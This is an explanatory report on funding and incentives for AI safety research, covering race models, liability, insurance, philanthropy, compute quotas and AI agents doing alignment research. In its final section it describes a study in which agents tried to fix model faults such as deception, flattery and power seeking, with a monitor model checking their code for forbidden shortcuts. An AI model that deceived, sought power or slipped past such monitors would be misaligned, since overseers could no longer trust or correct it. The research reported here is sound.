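The 70% risk depends on some strong assumptions. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so a leader cannot offer to slow down if the others do. The estimate also assumes that no safety method makes a product more attractive and that teams cannot borrow methods from rivals, but human feedback made products more attractive, and rivals could borrow it.

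The result is also very sensitive to enmity. Most company leaders would presumably prefer a rival's safe success to a disaster that harms them too. If enmity were only 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. But low enmity makes teams more careful only if they know how dangerous their systems are. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely will see little reason to give up speed for safety, however it feels about its rivals.

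Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why companies might go too fast. They compete for commercial leadership, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, although a catastrophe would hit them all (the "hazard externality"). In his illustrative scenario, three companies race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. Removing the competition for leadership first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two outcomes. Its share of the gap falls to 65% when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, and to 44% if he also assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

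Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research. His percentages are therefore not estimates of how real companies behave. His calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race. The common rule also ignores losses to the public, so even perfectly coordinated companies might take more risk than society would want.

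Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that companies generally race harder when they have more competitors. He also finds that if every company published its capability discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. So although spillovers of safety research weaken the incentive to do it, spillovers of capability research weaken the incentive to race. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

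*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, another paper from 2026, casts doubt on the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. In its model, two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour it describes, firms that are level with each other both pause, unless they are already too far ahead of safety research. According to Gan's summary of the model, hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety. Firms that can respond to each other need to see whether a rival has really stopped. Companies respond to each other month by month, so the newer assumption is more realistic.

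Experiments with people support part of the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game of this kind, in which a safe move costs money and advances a player one step, while an unsafe move advances the player one and a half steps but adds to a private risk of a setback. The leader at the end takes the prize. Players in a game may not behave like company boards, and the rules make unsafe development faster by design. Still, the result fits Trout's observation that AI startups operating at large losses probably worry more about falling behind than about being sued over a rare disaster.

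### The race to the top

Dario Amodei accepts that commercial competition can reduce safety, but thinks a company can also use it to improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". A company develops good safety practices and publishes its methods. The practices attract staff and sometimes customers, so rivals adopt them to compete. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

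If this works, it partly solves the spillover problem. Anthropic cannot charge rivals for copying a published method, but it may get its money back by attracting better recruits. Amodei also wants rivals to copy its methods, because he wants to reduce the risk from every company's models.

There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Recruits and customers can easily see whether a company has made a commitment, but they have more trouble telling how well the company keeps it. Mowshowitz also worries that recruits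 may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of the practice's importance.

Anthropic's D was the best grade for existential safety in the 2025 index, and several other companies failed. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The recruitment story comes from Amodei, who was describing his own company's influence. Rivals plausibly copy practices that are cheap and visible, but there is much less evidence that Anthropic's example has led them to spend heavily on research into rare disasters.

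Mowshowitz's main objection is that by building frontier models in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages rivals to match its capabilities as well as its safeguards. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers those safeguards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes much of the point about capabilities, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that his company has tried to manage this tension for six years.

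Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic needs to be in front. Mowshowitz argues that it could set an example from second place. Amodei replies in effect that it could, but that a leader influences the others more. The answer depends on how much influence over safety Anthropic would lose by falling back, and how much its rivals would then slow down. Nobody has measured either. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way when one company adopts the coordinated pace, which gives some reason to doubt that one company can do much just by slowing down. An example on safeguards might work better than one on speed, because a rival may lose less by copying a safeguard than by giving up its position.

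### What liability law adds

Liability law can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its products. The company in the earlier example would then count the $250 million of public losses among its own costs. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules alongside new regulation, so that AI companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital, but both think it cannot ensure safety by itself.

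Trout explains that courts applying a standard of reasonable care tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practices of its industry. If all companies neglect the same research, a court may find that none of them was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so low standards across the industry are no defence. The reasonable-care standard, which Amodei prefers, would therefore be weakest in the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, where competition lowers safety at every company.

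Another limit is what a company can pay. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He thinks a bill of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but might have bankrupted several AI startups in 2025. OpenAI has become much larger since investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But the rogue swarm that Amodei forecasts would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least ten times what Trout thinks insurers could cover, and no payment could compensate for human extinction.

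Liability also depends on damage, and near misses may cause very little. For example, any compensation for the attack on Hugging Face would probably be small compared with the attack's importance as a warning.

### What insurers could and could not correct

After a near miss, an insurer can raise the company's premium or refuse to renew its cover until the company fixes the fault. Trout argues that insurance turns a large, uncertain future loss into a regular bill today, which managers with short-term targets are less likely to ignore. But insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer will pay for their accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh that effect.

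Insurers might also help with spillovers. If one insurer covered all the leading developers, it would pay fewer claims whichever of them used a new safety method, so it could fund research that no single developer would. Car insurers already support a joint institute that tests vehicles and develops safety technology. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer now uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it is backed by a government regulator that can withdraw a plant's licence.

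Insurance premiums do not remove the reward for finishing first. Trout expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety rather than the best level for society. They would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI that were unrelated to the products they insured. If developers were liable only for failing to take reasonable care, a monopoly insurer might even prefer low industry standards, since higher ones would expose its customers to more claims.

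The market alone is unlikely to provide suitable cover. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a law required many AI companies to buy modest general cover, he expects insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He recommends instead requiring only the few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, each buying about $2 billion or more of cover from an outside insurer. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a market failure for policies much above $500 million, so governments would have to encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer or threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk.

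Premiums alone might have little effect, because a developer could easily pay them and carry on as before. For cover of a few hundred million dollars, Trout expects premiums of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million, well under 1% of the more than $5 billion that OpenAI is estimated to have spent on research and development in 2024. The insurer's influence would come mainly from its power to inspect and to refuse cover, and refusing cover would stop a developer only if the law required insurance.

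## Who pays for safety research, and what more money can buy

If AI companies spend too little on safety research, other funders can make up part of the difference. By December 2026, people who had become rich from AI had promised enormous sums to charity, and some of that money will probably go to safety research. The amount and timing are much less certain, as is whether the field can use the money well.

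### What companies pay for

Outsiders have to guess what AI companies spend on safety research, but the count of 373 safety staff at four frontier companies allows a rough estimate. If we assume each employee costs $1 million a year, the four companies would spend about $370 million in total before paying for computing power. That is less than the roughly $550 million that grant-makers gave in 2025, although the companies say the headcount is too low.

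Companies announce what they give to outsiders, and little of it is clearly for research on controlling advanced systems. In August 2026, OpenAI offered 14 projects a total of $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The programme covers several subjects, including AI safety. The project at Yonsei University uses AI to examine how well the South Korean parliament oversees the government.

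Anthropic has made larger commitments. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits to help them use AI. These may be good causes, but they will not help people learn sooner how to control a dangerous system.

### The new fortunes

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded AI safety long before the current boom. Its founders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, but that total also covers global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said in July 2026 that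 it might grow a lot, though he did not expect it to dominate the field.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave only $7.5 million in 2024, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg report. Its largest grant that year was $1 million to a fund for AI safety. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made the foundation very rich. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and its grants for 2025 came to about $41 million. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The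 New York Times*.

Only some of this money is for safety. One of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's other announced grants include more than $125 million for medical and biological data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*) and $50 million for 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*). The mid-2026 estimate of $250 million in AI safety grants for the year would be about a quarter of the approved $1 billion.

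Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The charitable money comes from the company itself, its staff and its founders. The table uses Canelakes' figures for Anthropic. The founders' pledges are valued at the offering price, and everything else at the share price on 23 November.

| Source of money | Approximate value | Who decides | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
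| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion (end of 2025) | The foundation | It is already making grants |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic staff pledges and the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Mostly individual employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | The seven founders | Up to a year after the offering |

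Several of these sums are less certain than they look. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright. A charitable foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year and publish its tax returns, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains, but Anthropic's fund has neither duty. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let them recommend grants later and also have no annual minimum. OpenAI's staff will probably have to wait longer, because investors expect its share offering in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

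Most of this money has not been earmarked for safety either. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the company has mentioned donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic's staff may be more interested in safety research. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews suggesting that their money will go mainly to AI safety and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most measurable good per dollar. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. Before Anthropic's share offering, an adviser to philanthropists said in Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* that he had not yet seen "hard evidence of billions being committed" to big problems.

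If a tenth of the $70 billion in staff pledges and matching shares went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $700 million a year, more than grant-makers gave it in 2025. The fraction, the period and a steady share price are all assumptions. The combined value of the Anthropic fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion within four days of the first trading. A policy that slowed AI development might also lower the value of AI companies, and with it the budget for the research that the slowdown was meant to help.

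### What governments add

Governments can pay for research that no company would profit from, and their budgets do not rise and fall with the share prices of AI companies. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a research programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. Trout expects companies to neglect this sort of work. Besides making small seed grants, the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation offered $20 million in 2023 for work on safe machine learning, and Open Philanthropy paid part of it.

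These programmes are small compared with a company's research budget. In May 2026, Singapore brought funders and researchers together at a meeting intended to attract enough public and private investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. In the resulting list of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research money would not have prevented those incidents unless developers also had stronger reasons to use these methods.

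### Why independent research in China has little money

China has many rich people and capable researchers, but its independent safety groups have almost no money. The newsletter ChinaTalk blames funding rather than indifference to the risk. Its correspondent met people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but found few jobs for them beyond poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of other positions. This is one observer's account, but the laws it describes would discourage independent groups no matter how many people wanted to join them.

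Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could finance a sizeable research field. The Charity Law of 2016 makes that unlikely. It requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private money to support services it has already approved. In 2023, 37% of donations went to health, 25% to education and about 10% to scientific research. Companies supplied 77% of the money and individuals 22%, whereas in the United States individuals supplied 67%. The few enthusiasts who start a new cause therefore have fewer places to look for a first donor.

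Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Another 2016 law requires overseas non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities supervise them. A researcher at the British charity ODI found that many Chinese non-profits got 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and the same share from Chinese sources a few years after it.

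The state is left to lead, through institutions with other priorities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also works to make models more capable. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it builds models too. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed elsewhere and has no budget of its own. ChinaTalk considers much of this work valuable but worries that a young researcher in such a system has little chance to spend years on an idea before officials think it important.

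Some Chinese safety firms sell services instead. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* traces the demand to regulation. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The filing includes a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms and tests showing that the model handles sensitive questions as the regulator wants. Online vendors quoted between about $2,000 and $11,000 to prepare the filing. Larger firms such as RealAI also test models against deliberate attacks, monitor them after release and publish research on loss of control.

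This market has an advantage over voluntary safety work because a company cannot launch its product without the filing. But the rules are mainly about political and social content, so they create little demand for research on misaligned systems. Helping a chatbot avoid forbidden subjects does not make a more capable system easier to stop. ChinaTalk suggests this could change if regulators punished companies for what their AI agents did, because keyword lists would be useless and companies would need people who could find an agent's faults before it acted on them.

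### The demand for a third

In 2023, a group of prominent AI researchers from several countries, including China, called for a far larger shift of money than any grant programme has attempted. The version published in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It described this as comparable to what they spent on capabilities.

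They argued that greater computing power would not solve the main safety problems by itself, and that few people were working on them. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. Besides ordinary grants, they suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. They acknowledged that some of the problems might need breakthroughs, and that nobody knew whether technical work could solve them in time.

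OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 is estimated at more than $5 billion. If OpenAI alone had met the demand, it would have spent a third of that, about $1.7 billion, which is three times what the eleven grant-makers gave in 2025.

No public figure shows that a frontier company has met the target of spending a third of its research budget on safety. Safety staff made up at most 3.4% of employees in the March 2026 count, and even if that count missed four out of five of them, the true share would be about 17%. The comparison is imperfect because a company's share of safety staff can differ from its share of research spending on safety. Anthropic, which says all its main teams do safety work, could claim to have met the target already. The target also covered a broad range of work, including reducing bias and preparing society for misuse, so companies could meet it partly by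 relabelling what they already do. Such a target would need an agreed definition of safety work and someone to audit the accounts.

Sixth Tone reports two less demanding proposals from China, one for a fifth of researchers to work on safety and another for 10% of capital to go to it. It also cites Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, as saying at the time that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research. A lower target would be easier to accept, but a company would have the same reason to ignore it if competitors did not follow.

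### What money cannot buy quickly

A new researcher usually needs an experienced one to help choose a problem and to notice when a promising result is wrong. Experienced researchers are scarce because the field is young. According to the 2025 staffing analysis, at least 60% of the people in the field had joined within the previous three years. Higher salaries can attract experienced people from capability research or universities, but newcomers still need years to gain experience.

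Funders need the same experts to judge proposals. OpenAI received more than 400 applications for its 14 awards. With ten times the budget it could accept many more, but experts would still have to choose among them, which would leave them less time for research. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The organisations that distribute the money can also be fragile. OpenAI's largest grant of 2024 went to a safety fund run by an institute that announced in May 2025 that it was disbanding.

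Some research also needs access that grants can't buy. Credits let a researcher query a model that OpenAI already sells, but not examine its internal workings, retrain it or study a more capable unreleased version. Bengio and Hinton's group wanted regulators to make developers give outside auditors this deeper access from the start of a model's development. Without it, much of the new money will support work on older or openly available models, and the findings may not hold for the systems that cause the most concern.

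A researcher who depends on an AI company for both money and access has a reason not to antagonise it. Contracts can help. When OpenAI gave $2 million for research on AI and children, the participating teams kept control of their conclusions and could publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Such terms protect the results of the funded study but don't guarantee the researchers another grant. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that these organisations tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is".

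The dependence extends to people who report on the donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias, and having several unrelated funders would reduce that bias. The new fortunes will not add much variety in funders' views if most come from two companies whose staff have similar ideas about which research is important.

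### Leicht's warning about sudden wealth

Money for political work raises a related problem. Anton Leicht's *The Flood* compares the coming donations to the flooding of the Nile, which watered Egypt's fields only if people had dug channels for it. Leicht thinks well-spent political money could help American politicians take AI safety seriously. But Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and he says most of them follow the same strategy. Donors with large sums will either put too much into those few groups or hold back.

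Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that criticised the loss of state powers without mentioning the bill's safety measures. Leicht fears that other politicians will conclude that proposing a compromise on AI safety brings them only trouble.

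That group is connected to the Public First political network, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. Leicht doesn't accuse the existing groups of bad faith. They expect public concern about AI to grow, so they think a later bill will have better terms, and they need allies who would never accept this trade. He also admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He objects to nearly the whole movement depending on one judgement about timing. The strategy fails if dangerous systems arrive before the better bill, even if the groups were right about public opinion.

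Leicht also expects a backlash if donors spend too visibly and too narrowly. He says heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. He recommends that donors build a wider range of groups early, so that politicians of different parties can find advisers they trust. More groups would disagree more often, and a divided movement might have less bargaining power in Congress. But when groups share a strategy, a flaw in it affects all of them, and a research field that puts most of its money into one method runs the same risk.

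### An illustration with assumed numbers

Suppose that six years of safety work remain at today's staffing, and that the speed of the work grows only with the square root of the number of staff, because larger teams lose more effort to duplication, training and coordination. Quadrupling the staff would then double the speed and cut the remaining time to three years.

Now suppose that two of the six years cannot be shared out. An experiment may need to run for a fixed time, for instance, or researchers may have to understand one result before they can design the next study. Only the other four years get shorter. If *n* is the number of staff as a multiple of today's, the time required in years is

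$$Y(n) = 2 + \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With four times the staff, the work would take four years. If dangerous systems arrive in three, it would finish a year late. To finish on time by hiring alone, the field would need sixteen times its present staff, and no amount of hiring could shorten the work to less than two years.

This result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If speed grew in direct proportion to staff, quadrupling the staff would cut the four years of shareable work to one, and the research would finish just in time. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth for safety research.

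The example is also generous in assuming that all the new staff start at once and work as well as the existing staff. At the recent growth rate of 21% a year, technical safety staff would take more than seven years to quadruple. Even if money shortened that to one year, and the existing staff completed a year of the shareable work in the meantime, the total would be four and a half years. That is a year and a half less than without the extra hiring, which could be well worth the cost. But it still misses the three-year deadline, so society would also have to find another source of skilled labour or delay the dangerous systems.

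## Reserving computing power and AI labour for safety research

Many safety experiments need compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, as well as money and people. Frontier companies have other profitable uses for compute, so safety researchers get only what the companies decide to spare. Compute could also now substitute for scarce researchers, because AI agents can carry out some safety research.

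### Why compute is a bottleneck

To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, a researcher has to train the model, test it, and repeat this for every variant. With a small model, one round may take half an hour on a single chip. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers also need to run experiments on large models.

Inside a frontier company, safety experiments compete for chips with paying customers and with the development of the next model. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that demand for its compute had historically exceeded its capacity.

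Outside researchers can rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. Rented chips are enough to study models that anyone can download, but to study the newest unreleased models, outsiders need the developer's permission and usually its hardware.

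### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety began in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on large amounts of compute.

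OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got much less through the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. It published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had prevented more ambitious work. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

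Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start. In 2026, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by the *New Yorker*, which reported that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware.

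The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team would have had 20,000 chips for four years on the first reading and 5,000 on the second. On the third, giving the team 1% or 2% in the first year would have been consistent with the pledge, and the team did not last beyond that year.

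Even if OpenAI had delivered everything it pledged, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. A useful commitment would therefore have to state what the percentage applies to and when the team receives the compute, and let somebody outside the company check.

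Anthropic has since reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. One week is also too short to show a trend.

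### Who should give up the compute

If a regulator wanted a company to use more compute for safety research, the extra compute would have to come from its customers or from its capability research. Gan's paper compares these two sources. The company in his model divides its compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), with starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI system that automates programming to one that outperforms top human experts, at which point the frontier is "finished" and capability research stops.

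The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. With the notation slightly simplified, the risk at any moment and the overall probability of catastrophe are

$$\lambda = (h + kv)\,e^{-K}, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

Here *h* is the monthly risk of having a model at the current level of capability, *k* is the risk from each gain in capability, and *v* is the speed of those gains. *K* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk. Adding about 0.69 to *K* halves all later risk. *H* is the sum of *λ* over the whole period.

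The regulator tries to make *H* as small as possible within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would receive over the 18 months at full speed. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

Moving compute to safety research slows capability progress if the compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the exposure to risk at each level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers.

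But slower research also costs customers something. They wait longer for better models, and for the chips that become free when capability research ends. Let *R* be the risk removed by moving one more unit of compute into safety, and *c* the services that customers lose as a result. Capability research is the cheaper source when

$$\frac{R_{\text{research}}}{c_{\text{research}}} > \frac{R_{\text{customers}}}{c_{\text{customers}}}.$$

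Research removes 25% more risk per unit, so customers lose less service for the same reduction in risk as long as each unit of research takes less than 25% more service from them. Whether it does depends on how much their service would improve once the frontier was finished. The comparison below starts after customers have given up some compute and have 35.2% left. It gives lost service in units of Gan's service index.

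| Customers' share of compute after the frontier is finished | Improvement in service at that moment | Cost of a unit from customers | Cost of a unit from research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 64% | 39.3 | 66.1 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 34% | 39.3 | 49.1 | Equal |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 13% | 39.3 | 37.1 | Capability research |

Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of compute, so increasing customers' share from 35.2% to 63.5% improves service by only 34%, which is the threshold. If finishing would help customers more than that, they lose a lot by waiting and should give up the compute themselves. If it would help them less, capability research should give up some too.

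### What else the model finds

Safety research reduces risk more when it is done early. At full speed, the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75%. Raising safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8%, taken from customers' share, reduces it to about 58%. Spending the same budget mostly at the beginning, when more than a third of all compute goes to safety, reduces it to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because there is less compute and models are less capable at that stage. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

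With a larger limit on lost services, capability research becomes the better source of chips, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once the limit exceeds about 30%, research is the better source even if customers could use every freed chip.

The threshold also depends on what share of its compute a company already spends on research. Above 64%, research is the cheaper source of safety compute in every case, because losing one percentage point then delays research less. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for paying customers. Gan concludes from this that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share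 could still be below 64%.

These answers about who should pay are more robust than the probabilities. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a productivity for safety research at which a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability to 40%. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the probability at full speed would be 98%, and reserving nearly the same constant share for safety would reduce it only to 97%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the frontier is finished. If the danger continued in full, the same share would leave the probability at 99%.

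Other assumptions favour the regulator, namely that it can see exactly how the company uses its compute, that customers cannot leave for an unregulated rival, and that the rival does not respond to the rule. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also improves capability. The difficulty of telling safety research from capability research therefore affects the policy as well as the accounts.

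### Minimum shares and how to check them

To get around this problem, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggest several tentative options in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). One is for the US government to require each frontier company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside users and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares.

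The auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company would have little reason to secretly use this compute for capability research, because its rivals could read the results and outsiders could notice an obvious abuse. The government would also measure the capabilities of the newest models and adjust the minimum shares if progress was faster or slower than it wanted.

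With these figures, at most 5% of compute would remain for capability research. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of its compute, so a cut from 50% to 5% would slow capability research to about a third of its previous speed. The rule would therefore slow capability research substantially as well as fund safety research, and a government that wanted only the funding could choose a lower minimum for outside users.

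Even with publication, a company could meet its quota with large experiments that taught nobody anything, though other researchers would be able to see the waste and complain about it. Publication would also give every competitor the safety methods that improve capability.

Auditors would also need better records than companies now keep. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than by task, and that its 6% estimate relied on approximate labels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. This would make another dispute like the one over Superalignment less likely, if the evaluators could publish their findings.

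### AI systems as safety researchers

OpenAI's plan for the Superalignment team depended on an automated researcher that did not exist in 2023. By 2026, Anthropic was testing something similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April demonstration in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week.

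In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could invent training methods that correct known faults in AI models. It covered ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented claims, power seeking and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, and another program scored the model. All five agents could see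 the results and build on one another's methods.

The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

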